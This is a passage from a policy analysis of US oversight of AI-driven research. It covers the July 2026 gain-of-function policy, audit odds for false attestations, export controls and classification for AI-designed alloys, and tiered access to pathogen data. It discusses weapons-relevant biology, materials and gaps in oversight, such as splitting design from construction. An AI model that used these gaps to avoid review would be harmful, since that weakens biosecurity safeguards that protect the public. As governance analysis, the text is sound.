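The yearly check applies only to projects that went to the ITPRB. For other projects, the policy relies on the investigator to notice odd results. That is plausible in a conventional laboratory, where the person who notices such a result usually planned the experiment. When software picks the experiments and a robot runs them overnight, a result may sit in a database for days before anyone looks at it. The 24-hour rule does not specify whether the period starts when the machine records the result or when a person understands it, so a laboratory should settle that in its own procedures.

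### Designs that exist only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including AI work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern takes part. The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF, even if the design came from a computer.

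A team that only trains models still has to evaluate its work and attest to the result, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. But DGOF is research "with a biological agent", so a team that works only with data will usually be able to say that its work is not DGOF.

There are good reasons to put the checkpoint at the making stage. A design file cannot infect anyone, and someone still has to make the design work. A checkpoint there also covers designs from every source, whether a federal model, a foreign one or a scientist's own idea. A rule against risky computation would have to define it in a workable way, which is hard when vaccine developers and enzyme engineers use the same protein model. A five-person IRE also could not read every sequence that a model proposes.

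The weakness is that one person may create a design and another may build it. In a case much like the one Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, a private laboratory could build a design that a federally funded team had published, and the policy would stop neither of them. A team could also seek separate federal grants for the modelling and the laboratory work, and reviewers of the modelling grant would have little to examine. The policy's definition of serious societal consequences "could include an information hazard", so its drafters accepted that information alone can do damage, but they gave nobody the job of checking a risky model or dataset before its release.

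Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the government's biosecurity advisers were already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others warned in an open letter that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. They proposed mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders, which also acts at the making stage. The letter therefore gives some support to drawing the line there, but it also shows how much that line depends on other controls.

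On balance, the rule makes sense for running a model but much less for openly releasing one, because a release is irreversible. The policy does not prevent a university from having its IRE review planned releases, which would close part of the gap. The Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no deadline and no authority over individual projects. The office must revisit the whole policy at least every four years, though AI can change considerably in that time.

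### Project A, with and without a plant pathogen

The scientist who leads Project A first has to ask whether her soil bacterium is a biological agent. It causes no disease, but the definition includes microbes that can cause "deterioration" of "material of any kind", and the team chose this one because it breaks down plant matter. Read literally, the definition might cover it. The second test settles the question, because this strain has no realistic way to harm society on a large scale. She attests that the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, the university certifies the application, and the ITPRB sees it only if it comes up in an audit.

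She cannot attest to each enzyme individually, because the model has not yet proposed most of them. She can instead describe the project's limits: which bacterium the team will use, which family of enzymes the model may alter, and what the robots will measure. A proposal outside those limits would need a new decision from a person before anyone ordered DNA. The policy requires continuous evaluation but does not explain how to evaluate designs that don't exist yet, and written limits are a practical way to meet the requirement.

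The policy covers both the university and the national laboratory but does not specify whose IRE should lead if a concern arises. The two institutions should agree on this, and on who has the authority to stop the robots, before work starts.

Now suppose the team wants to replace the soil bacterium with a related one that infects a food crop, while keeping the AI tool, the enzymes and the commercial aim the same. The new organism is plainly a biological agent, since it harms plants. A change that helps it break down dead plant matter might also make it more damaging to living plants, which is the first outcome on the list. The sixth outcome specifically mentions plants, and the policy gives the loss of a crop or an export market as an example of serious harm. If experts saw more than a trivial chance of such an outcome, the project would become potential DGOF.

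The team would then need an initial analysis from the IRE, a full assessment, a mitigation plan and a review by the ITPRB that can take up to 90 days. The obvious mitigation is to test the improved enzymes in the harmless bacterium instead of the pathogen, which restores the original project. Such substitutions do not always work. Gillum and colleagues describe a long dispute in virology, in which critics of risky experiments recommend safer stand-ins and many virologists reply that these fail to reproduce how a dangerous virus behaves. Project A loses little by the change because it studies enzyme chemistry, but a team studying how the crop disease spreads would lose much more.

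A version of Project A that needed the pathogen could not have started in late November 2026 anyway. The suspension in Executive Order 14292 continues for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviewers are in place. The most likely funder, the Department of Agriculture (USDA), has refused new applications for DGOF research since June 20, 2025. If the team had switched organisms midway through an existing grant, it would have had to stop and report the change.

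### What an audit can catch

Most projects will end with a negative attestation, so the system depends heavily on these attestations being correct. The ITPRB may audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year.

Suppose that investigators file eight false negative attestations in a year and the ITPRB audits the full 25%. Each has a 75% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all eight escape is 0.75^8, or about 10%, so the auditors have about a 90% chance of pulling at least one. If they recognise only half of the false attestations they read, each has a 12.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.875^8, or about 66%.

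On average, though, the auditors would catch only one of the eight. An investigator with a single false attestation would have a seven in eight chance of going undetected. The 25% audit rate is also a maximum, and there is no minimum. If the ITPRB had the staff to audit only 5%, and still recognised half of the false attestations it read, the chance of catching any of the eight would be about 18%.

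Random audits can therefore show whether false attestations are common and give investigators a reason to be careful, but they are a poor way to find one dangerous project. Auditors would do better if they also chose some files by risk, such as those that involve a known pathogen or an AI system with wide freedom to choose experiments. In AI-directed work, an attestation that is accurate at the time of application can become wrong six months later if the model produces designs that nobody foresaw, and an auditor who reads only the original proposal will miss the change.

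### Penalties

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may also treat an individual's violation as the employer's, so one laboratory's mistake could cost a university far more than that laboratory's grant.

From January 2027, awards are also to include a term based on the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Under that law, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private citizen, such as a former laboratory member, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

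A false statement counts only if it is "material", meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The new term has recipients confirm in advance that compliance with the policy is material. This strengthens the government's case but does not guarantee a win, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it so. If a court agreed that compliance was material, a recipient that knowingly made a false attestation on a $1 million grant could owe $3 million before penalties.

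An honest mistake would not violate the False Claims Act, but it could still violate the policy, which lists failure "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" among the grounds for losing funds. An investigator can therefore face a five-year ban for missing something in her own results. The policy does not require agencies to distinguish a reasonable misjudgement from carelessness, so how harsh it is in practice will depend on whether they do.

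### The paused projects and the argument over wording

The executive order has already led to one large test of how officials apply these definitions. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced in June that the agency would terminate or suspend dangerous gain-of-function work and told grant holders to review their own projects by the end of that month. NIH suspended more than 40 awards in July. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which advocates for research and treatment on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. In a letter, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

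Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under the clause on resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group argues that most of these studies used standard methods to learn how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. NIH specialists had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe before Memoli put them back on the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's reply that staff had been asked only to identify projects that might qualify and had no authority to shorten the list. NIH added that the pause was temporary and that each project would receive a final decision under the new oversight process.

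That is a coherent reading of the order, but it has seriously disrupted research because the process took so long to arrive. When the new policy came out, NIH kept 40 projects on hold. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, and some studied antibodies without using a pathogen. The agency had also paused at least several more projects. These details come from a *Science* report, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

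Critics expect the permanent policy to cause similar trouble. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has campaigned for tighter control of risky pathogen research for more than a decade. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus and thought it clearer than what came before. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that he is much less sure of its successor, which he thinks officials could apply in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results.

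The American Society for Microbiology objects to the prohibition itself. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and training than risk banning work that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

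Officials have responded to some of these concerns. The U.S. Government's summary of the policy calls it a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones and should not impede basic or applied research or the development of medical countermeasures. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues that funding agencies will no longer judge the risks of their own projects. This addresses Doran's question, since an agency that wants a project to succeed is badly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous.

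The claim that the policy is clear is harder to accept, because its text is inconsistent. One passage requires an IRE only at institutions whose research has the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. The policy permits potential DGOF after review, yet its definition of a risk mitigation plan states that the plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF. It also gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another. Guidance could fix all of these inconsistencies, but until it does, a cautious university will follow the stricter reading.

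None of this proves that scientists are abandoning useful work. The suspended grants are direct evidence of disruption, but an emergency order caused them, and the permanent review process may release some. A wider effect would be hard to measure because it would mean counting applications that scientists never wrote. Complaints about vague wording also predate this policy. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who supported the aims of that year's policy but called it ambiguous and said they lacked the money and federal guidance to carry it out. They wanted tighter definitions with practical examples. Like the 2024 policy, the July 2026 policy leaves most of that detail to guidance.

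### Missed and coming deadlines

The policy set three deadlines, counted from July 20, 2026.

| Date | Task | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Agencies set up the ITPRB | Unconfirmed, with no public list of members apparent |
| November 17, 2026 | Agencies issue guidance, and officials list the foreign entities of concern | Missed by NIH; no public list of entities apparent |
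| January 16, 2027 | Institutions set up IREs, name a contact and start annual training; agencies add the new terms to awards | Still to come |

The evidence on the second deadline is fairly good. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its "watchlist" of future changes on November 24 and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list was otherwise up to date, since it included NIH's November 13 guidance on DNA screening. In some accounts, the deadline runs from the public release on July 28, which would move it to November 25, but under the policy's own text it runs from the date of issue.

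It is less certain whether the government met the first deadline. The policy requires the ITPRB to provide its members' names, and *Science* reported that the list would be public. The lack of a public list suggests a delay, but the government could have formed the panel without announcing it.

The delay keeps paused projects on hold, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ties their release to the agency's own requirements. It also means universities have to build committees and training courses by mid-January with no federal standard for what the committees should decide. Butler Snow, a law firm, advised institutions to start preparing without waiting for guidance. A university can sensibly appoint its IRE and contact now, and wait to set detailed criteria until the agencies publish theirs.

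### The draft NIH biosafety policy

NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules, which address accidents and exposures in research of any purpose. The July 2026 policy covers research that could make an agent more dangerous. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, proposes to replace guidelines that date back almost 50 years and apply mainly to genetically engineered material. The proposed policy would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply it to all its covered research, regardless of who funds the work.

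The draft would reduce checks on low-risk work and tighten them elsewhere. At present, the full institutional biosafety committee must review every project that needs its approval. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve several lower-risk classes of experiment on the committee's behalf (NIH 2026, table comparing the old and new rules). Institutions would have to report to NIH any incident at the two highest containment levels and post all incident reports on a public website, including those for minor incidents that they now handle internally.

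The original Project A might qualify for the quicker review because its modified bacterium causes no disease. The version with the crop pathogen would fall outside the draft if the pathogen could not make people ill, because NIH proposes to exclude such plant pathogens. This riskier version would then get no review under the biosafety policy but a demanding review under the July 2026 policy. A university that relied on its biosafety committee to spot potential DGOF would miss this version, so the investigator's attestation has to go to someone who knows about plant disease.

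The draft applies to work "in laboratory settings", so it would not cover purely computational design either. The comment period closed on October 19, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. The final version would take effect six months after publication, so the current guidelines will remain in force until at least the middle of 2027.

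## Reviewing a materials project for military and weapons uses

Project B's alloys fall outside both the July 2026 policy and the draft biosafety rules, so its managers must rely on older controls. Most of these limit who may receive a material or the knowledge behind it, rather than what a laboratory may make.

The difference comes from the law. A treaty bans biological weapons, so a reviewer can count any step towards one as a harm. Fighter engines, where Project B's alloys might end up, are lawful, and the government that funds the project also buys them. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission website, *A National Mission to Accelerate Science Through Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI-guided discovery of "alloys, polymers, and composites vital to defense and industry" among the mission's aims. So for most materials, officials worry mainly about which other countries get the results.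 Toxic chemicals are closer to biology, because a treaty bans chemical weapons too.

### What makes a material dual-use

The Commerce Control List, the main American list of civilian goods with military uses, is a good guide to the materials that concern governments. The list, available on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines many of these materials by measurable properties.

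| Class | Ordinary uses | Weapons concern | What the list measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-resistant alloys | Power turbines, airliners | Fighter engines, missiles | Composition, life under load, production process |
| Fibres and composites | Aircraft parts, sports equipment | Missile bodies, uranium centrifuges | Stiffness and strength for their weight |
| High-temperature ceramics | Furnace parts | Missile nose tips, rocket nozzles | Melting point, reinforcement, machinability |
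| Energetic materials | Mining, satellite launches | Warheads, missile propellant | Named substances, particle size, density, detonation speed |
| Nuclear-relevant materials | X-ray windows, reactor parts | Nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment | Purity, isotopes, strength, dimensions |
| Toxic chemicals and their precursors | Pesticides, plastics | Chemical weapons | Named chemicals |

Physical form often matters as well. One entry covers aluminium alloys that can reach a tensile strength (the pull a metal withstands before it breaks) of 460 megapascals, but only as tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 mm across, so a coin-sized sample is not covered. The main entry for heat-resistant alloys excludes those formulated specially for coatings. If an AI model proposes only a composition, the reviewer therefore has only part of the information needed to apply the list.

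### Reviews of people and reviews of research

No general American policy appears to require materials scientists to assess how their work could be misused and attest to that assessment, as the July 2026 policy requires of biologists. Funding agencies run security reviews, but these mostly examine the people involved in the research. Georgia Tech (2025) lists the main risk factors, which include membership of foreign talent programmes, links to blacklisted organisations and funding from a strategic competitor. The Department of Defense's *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research* extends such checks to research meant for open publication.

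A few reviews also consider the subject. One, included in a comparison by Utah State University, weighs "potential foreseeable national security applications", beginning with quantum information. That is close to a dual-use question, but the review aims to keep research from rival governments, so it does little about domestic misuse.

Germany's main research funder and its national academy have encouraged universities to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research in every discipline, including materials science. These committees cover more fields than the American reviewers of risky biology, but they have much less power because they are part of scientists' self-regulation and mostly give advice.

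### The Energy Department's colour code

At the national laboratories, the closest equivalent is the Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026). The department called for it in 2018 to protect emerging research that classification and export rules did not cover. Red topics are restricted, yellow topics are on a watch list, and green topics need no extra controls. The matrix applies only to dealings with China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea, and with their nationals. It is meant to protect economic competitiveness, and other rules cover weapons.

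Project B has no obvious place in the matrix, which covers six areas: quantum technology, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, biology and particle accelerators. The AI section defers to the field in which scientists apply the AI, so an agent that searches for battery materials gets its colour from the battery section, but there is no equivalent section for an alloy agent. In 2025 the department removed a heading on materials and fabrication from the quantum section because it found nothing inherently sensitive in basic work of that kind.

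Berkeley Lab's A-Lab, where AI plans recipes and robots mix and heat powders to make new inorganic compounds, shows how the colours might work. If the A-Lab made a new battery material, studies of the basic phenomenon would be green. The work would turn yellow once the material roughly matched the best existing performance in a small test cell. A prediction that the material might reach that performance would not by itself make the work red, because the department judges actual readiness and disregards a project's ambitions.

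The public version of the scheme omits the red topics, according to Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* page. A Berkeley scientist planning new research asks the division director for a first decision, and the director brings in a specialist if necessary. The laboratory has also built the check into its procedures for new agreements, new staff and foreign travel.

### Is the subject classified?

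Project B's managers should first determine whether the work is classified, because classification overrides the other rules. A power station alloy found with open data is very unlikely to be classified. That could change if the team used measurements from a weapons programme, or if a partner asked for properties that match a weapon component. The laboratory's classification officer should decide, since the team may not know which details are secret.

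The Genesis Mission's separate challenge on nuclear weapons materials is much more sensitive. The Department of Energy plans to include AI agents that would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass the best ones to scientists. The department also expects the weapons workflow to serve as a model for civilian aerospace, energy and chemicals. Software may therefore move between the programmes even when the data cannot, and each move is a reason to repeat the classification check.

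Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about weapon design and the production of nuclear material is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An AI model could therefore, in principle, generate classified information that nobody has read.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but a law, regulation or government policy requires people to protect it. The Energy Department's matrix uses the CUI label sparingly. Research on a red topic does not carry the label while the work is under way, but a draft paper does until the laboratory approves its release. Project B is more likely to receive CUI from outside, for example in a government file of test data.

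### Is the property or process on a list?

Suppose Project B concentrates on nickel alloys. Part of the relevant entry covers nickel aluminides with 15% to 38% aluminium by weight and at least one other alloying element. Because this part depends only on composition, a short program can check it exactly.

Another part depends on performance. It covers nickel alloys made from certain specially produced powders if they survive for 10,000 hours at 650 °C under a stress of 676 MPa or pass a separate test of repeated loading. The regulation names a standard test for the first property, but 10,000 hours is almost 14 months, so a robotic laboratory that makes a new sample every day cannot run the full test on each one. Engineers usually extrapolate from shorter and harsher tests, and alloy makers often leave the figure out of their published specifications. The team may therefore have an alloy for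 a year without knowing for certain whether it meets the threshold.

A predicted alloy that nobody has made is not yet a controlled metal, but a detailed recipe for it could fall under the list's separate entries for technology needed to develop or produce controlled materials. How much detail makes a composition controlled technology is a matter of judgement. In a doubtful case, the laboratory can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the list. Even if an item is not on the list, an exporter may still need a licence if it knows that the buyer is building certain weapons.

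### Will the team publish?

Much of this no longer matters if the results qualify as fundamental research. The exemption goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies protested, according to Physics Today. A National Academy of Sciences study had found in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but that little of it came through universities or open publication.

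President Reagan's administration responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work, and it should decide this before awarding the money. The directive also lets agencies review ongoing projects for classification, which *Physics Today* called a loophole.

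The export regulations now contain a similar rule. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results fall outside those regulations if the team intends to publish them and is free to do so. The team is still considered free to publish if a sponsor reads a draft to protect its own confidential data, or if a federal laboratory runs its usual review before release.

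The exemption covers knowledge and software but not objects, so a metal sample that Project B posts to the partner university needs its own check. It also does not cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research. A team can lose the exemption through an agreement that looks routine. Berkeley Lab tells its scientists that the exemption does not apply if they have accepted limits on team members' citizenship or a sponsor's right to approve publications. If Project B gave a turbine company a veto over its papers in return for furnace data, the team would have to check its own results against the list as well.

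A decision to hold back a worrying result has a similar effect, because knowledge that the laboratory chooses to restrict becomes subject to the export regulations. The regulations then help to protect a truly dangerous result, but they do not apply to what a team publishes, so protection depends mostly on the decision whether to publish.

### Who will see the unpublished data?

BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country or countries of nationality. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt. A release can be a conversation, an email or a look at equipment that reveals the technology, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. Sharing a password that opens controlled files can also require authorisation,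 which matters on a shared system such as the Platform. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* page notes that the separate rules for military items regulate similar releases without using the term "deemed export".

If a doctoral student on a visa joins Project B, she can see the project's own unpublished results, provided the team is free to publish them and intends to. If the turbine company then supplies a controlled process for making alloy powder, without asking for a veto over papers, the results can keep their exemption, but the student may need a licence before she reads the company's file. She would no longer need one if she became a permanent resident. Sending the file to colleagues at the partner university abroad would be an ordinary export.

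Nationality matters less in the department's funding decisions. Its reviewers do not treat foreign birth or citizenship as a risk factor in itself, according to the University of Michigan's *DOE RTES Framework for Financial Assistance and Loan Activities Summary* (2024). A manager could therefore clear a foreign scientist for a grant and still need a licence to show her a particular document.

Red topics in the matrix require much more review. The local federal office has to agree to pursue the request, the Department of Energy's intelligence office vets the visitor, and an under secretary makes the final decision. The department recommends applying 45 days ahead. Visitors doing research under a user agreement at many of the department's large open facilities are exempt from this process.

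### Open data and combined records

These rules assume that sensitive results come from sensitive inputs, and AI weakens that assumption. Suppose Project B's model learns only from published measurements and then predicts an alloy that would pass the nickel threshold. The model used no controlled data, and the team may publish the prediction. Under the export rules, the team could publish a ranked list of the fifty best alloys for a jet engine as freely as one mediocre candidate.

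The Energy Department's matrix handles this better because it treats a model as yellow if its output falls in a yellow area, even if the training data were green. That is the right test for a predictive model, since users care about what it can find. But the test doesn't help with alloys, which have no area of their own in the matrix.

Records that are harmless separately can also be sensitive together. Furnace bookings, metal purchases and test temperatures might together show which component a weapons plant is redesigning, even if each reveals nothing alone. Officials have long been able to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items do not. Somebody had to notice the connection in a paper archive, but a model trained on the whole archive may reveal it when answering a routine question.

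Handling classified and unclassified records together is a practical problem for the Genesis Mission. One of its challenges is to digitise more than eight decades of nuclear records, which include both classified weapons tests and unclassified science. The Department of Energy lists "cross-classification data governance" among the things it still has to develop for another system, which would help emergency teams respond to nuclear threats. A cautious laboratory would train separate models on classified and open records, then have a classification officer question the open model before outsiders use it.

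### A search with 100,000 candidates

The number of results also causes problems. Suppose the model proposes 100,000 nickel alloys and estimates the highest stress each would survive for 10,000 hours at 650 °C. An alloy meets the listed threshold if its true figure is at least 676 MPa. To illustrate with invented numbers, assume that the true figures follow a bell curve with an average of 526 MPa and a standard deviation of 75 MPa, and that the model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 40 MPa.

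About 2,275 of the alloys would actually reach the threshold, because it is two standard deviations above the average. The predictions vary more than the true values, with a standard deviation of √(75² + 40²) = 85 MPa. The team can flag only the alloys predicted to reach the threshold, or allow for error by also flagging those predicted to fall short by up to 80 MPa.

| Flag predictions of at least | Alloys flagged | Flagged correctly | Missed | One person's review time, at 10 minutes each |
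|---|---|---|---|---|
| 676 MPa | 3,880 | 1,635 | 640 | 16 weeks |
| 596 MPa | 20,500 | 2,257 | 18 | 85 weeks |

More than half of the alloys the first filter flags are false alarms, and it misses 28% of the alloys that matter. The second filter catches nearly all the alloys that matter but creates over a year and a half of work for one person.

The legal position is less daunting than the table suggests, because this part of the entry also depends on the process used to make the alloy. The team can use software to sort the candidates by composition and intended process, and have its specialist review only those it plans to make or share. If the robots will make only 50 alloys, the specialist can review them in little more than a day. The team still needs to decide whether to release the complete list, because the list itself might be valuable to an engine developer.

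Software may eventually take over more of this review. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) lists classifying controlled items as a possible application of AI. But if a classifier relies on predicted properties, its results cannot be more certain than those predictions.

### Proposed checks on AI-designed materials

Some materials researchers see little in their work to check for misuse. Machine-learning papers often include a questionnaire that asks about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) answers that models for simulating materials atom by atom "pose no high risk for misuse". *CrystalREPA* (2026), on generating crystal structures, cites its use of existing benchmark data. *MSP-LLM* (2026) gives the reason that its model only produces plans for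 making inorganic materials. This last reason is weak, because a plan for making a material can be more useful to a weapons programme than the material's structure.

*Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, acknowledges in its impact statement that targeted design could produce materials with harmful security implications. Four papers are too few to represent the field, but a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), also cites earlier research that found a "lack of awareness and consensus" about preventing misuse of scientific AI.

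Proposals for checks are still at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery* (2025) recommends ethical guidelines that draw on synthetic biology's safety protocols. Some of those protocols, such as having a named person approve risky work, would transfer easily. Screening would be harder to copy, because an alloy's danger depends on its performance, form and quantity as well as its formula.

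The most concrete proposal, *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), concerns chemicals and addresses two weaknesses of existing filters. Searching a list for exact matches misses any structure that is not on it, while searching for similar structures catches more but does not prove that they are comparably dangerous. The proposed system therefore examines the molecule and the requested activity separately, and can block the action from outside the AI model. A materials laboratory could likewise review the material and the requested activity separately, since asking for an alloy's melting point is different from asking how to produce it by the tonne.

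Tests of general-purpose models are also covering more fields. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), for example, includes risks from materials physics and nuclear physics. Such a benchmark can show whether a chatbot gives dangerous help, but it does not measure what a specialised alloy model can discover.

### Whether materials need their own review

Set side by side, the two American systems differ in almost every respect.

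| | Biology, under the July 2026 policy | Materials, under existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Seven outcomes that could seriously harm society | Listed properties, processes and subjects |
| Who decides first | The scientist, before applying for money | Agency and laboratory officials, then the exporter |
| Who has to comply | Institutions with federal life sciences funding | Anyone, for export control and nuclear secrets |
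| Main power | Refuse or stop the funding | Restrict who receives the result |
| Open publication | The mitigation plan can cover it | Usually outside export control |

A clear advantage of existing controls is that export law applies even to a private company with no grant. An alloy also does not copy itself as a microbe does, and few organisations could turn one into an engine. A general review would struggle to separate safe projects from risky ones, because almost any stronger or lighter metal has some military use. A broad definition can also stop a lot of ordinary research, as it did when NIH suspended tuberculosis grants.

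The opposing argument is that nothing in the present system requires anyone to consider the harm before an open release. Export control cannot fill that gap because it mostly exempts research intended for publication. Classification could, but only if officials recognise the problem in time. Sokhansanj and Arnold name advanced materials and nuclear science among the fields where AI-accelerated discovery raises governance problems like those in biology.

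Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California announced in July 2026 that it would lead 10 Genesis projects, including one on materials development, and join 19 others. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns on the laboratory, raises a different objection, that even projects described as basic science may strengthen the people, models and computers behind nuclear weapons. It wants the laboratory to disclose those connections. None of the controls in this section would produce that disclosure, since their purpose is to keep knowledge from outsiders.

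For structural alloys such as Project B's, the existing controls are probably enough if someone applies them in order and records the answers. The case for a dedicated review is much stronger for energetic materials, toxic chemicals and nuclear processing, where a small quantity or a single method can matter. Limiting the review to those classes, and to the release of models, datasets and production methods, would exempt most materials science. It would also be consistent with *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which favours risk-based safeguards over rules for whole scientific fields.

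The Energy Department could begin without new legislation, because it already considers new areas for its matrix each year. It would have to widen the matrix's purpose as well as its list of topics, since a matrix about competition with five countries is not suited to dangerous results that are open to everyone. In the meantime, Project B's managers should repeat their four decisions whenever the target temperature rises, a new partner joins or the team prepares to release the model.

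## Controlling access to sensitive data, models and computing

Project A will produce thousands of enzyme measurements, and Project B will produce a model that predicts alloys. Other researchers will want both. Full publication lets anyone check and extend the work, and many funders and journals expect it. The alternative is managed access, in which the owner shares a tool or dataset only after someone has checked the user's identity and purpose. Riskier items get stricter checks.

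An owner can control access to a model's training data, to the finished model, or to the computers used to train and run it. Restricting data can prevent a model from developing a dangerous ability, whereas restricting the model only limits who may use an ability it already has. The most detailed proposals concern biology, so Project A is the main example here. Project B's managers would start from export control and classification.

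### Five levels for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much each type could add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. The levels have no legal force. In the table, "eukaryotes" are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi.

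| Level | What falls in it | Condition for access | Technical restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genome sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Activity logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use, a record of the user's stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and stability, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | As above, plus physical security keys and hidden markers in the data |
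| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the specific use | As above, plus a secure research environment, decoy records and checks on how the user types |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | As above, plus facial recognition and fuller records of where data came from |

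The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. Sequence data are the text of a virus's genome, while functional data record what changes to that text do. Bloomfield and colleagues place most functional data at higher levels because living cells are so complicated that a model will struggle to work out these effects from sequences alone. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail. Several models already use only sequences to predict how well a virus will fare, and if that approach became generally reliable, BDL-1 data would deserve much tighter control.

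Some of the technical restrictions are more developed than others. Download limits and security keys are routine in other industries. But editing the data can remove hidden markers, and a check on typing habits needs months of records for each user. Masking data even from a system's own administrators throughout a research project may be impossible. A laboratory that adopted BDL-3 today would therefore rely mainly on approving users carefully and keeping the data on a locked system.

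### The 1% estimate

Supporters of the levels expect them to leave nearly all biological data open. The usual estimate, that they would restrict about 1%, comes from an interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, *Bioinfohazards*. The host asked Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped devise the levels, whether BDL-0 would hold 99% of the data. Pannu called that "a pretty good guess" but said no figures supported it, because nobody tracks these datasets comprehensively. Pannu also guessed that the top two levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, but noted that little is known about private ones.

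Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to how many people the rules would affect. Suppose an archive holds one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and the levels restrict 1% of it by volume, or ten terabytes. If a typical restricted dataset is one gigabyte, that is 10,000 datasets. Microscope images and raw sequencing files take up a lot of space, but a table of mutations and their effects may fit in an email. A virologist might encounter restrictions every day even if a soil scientist never does. An agency that wants to adopt the levels should first count the datasets and laboratories in its own portfolio.

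### Who decides the level

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would set rules for which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level. Classification would then take four steps.

1. Before collecting data, the principal investigator assigns a level, ideally with a simple tool that the Board provides.
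2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the choice by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The Board itself reviews the most worrying types of experiment.
4. An investigator who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

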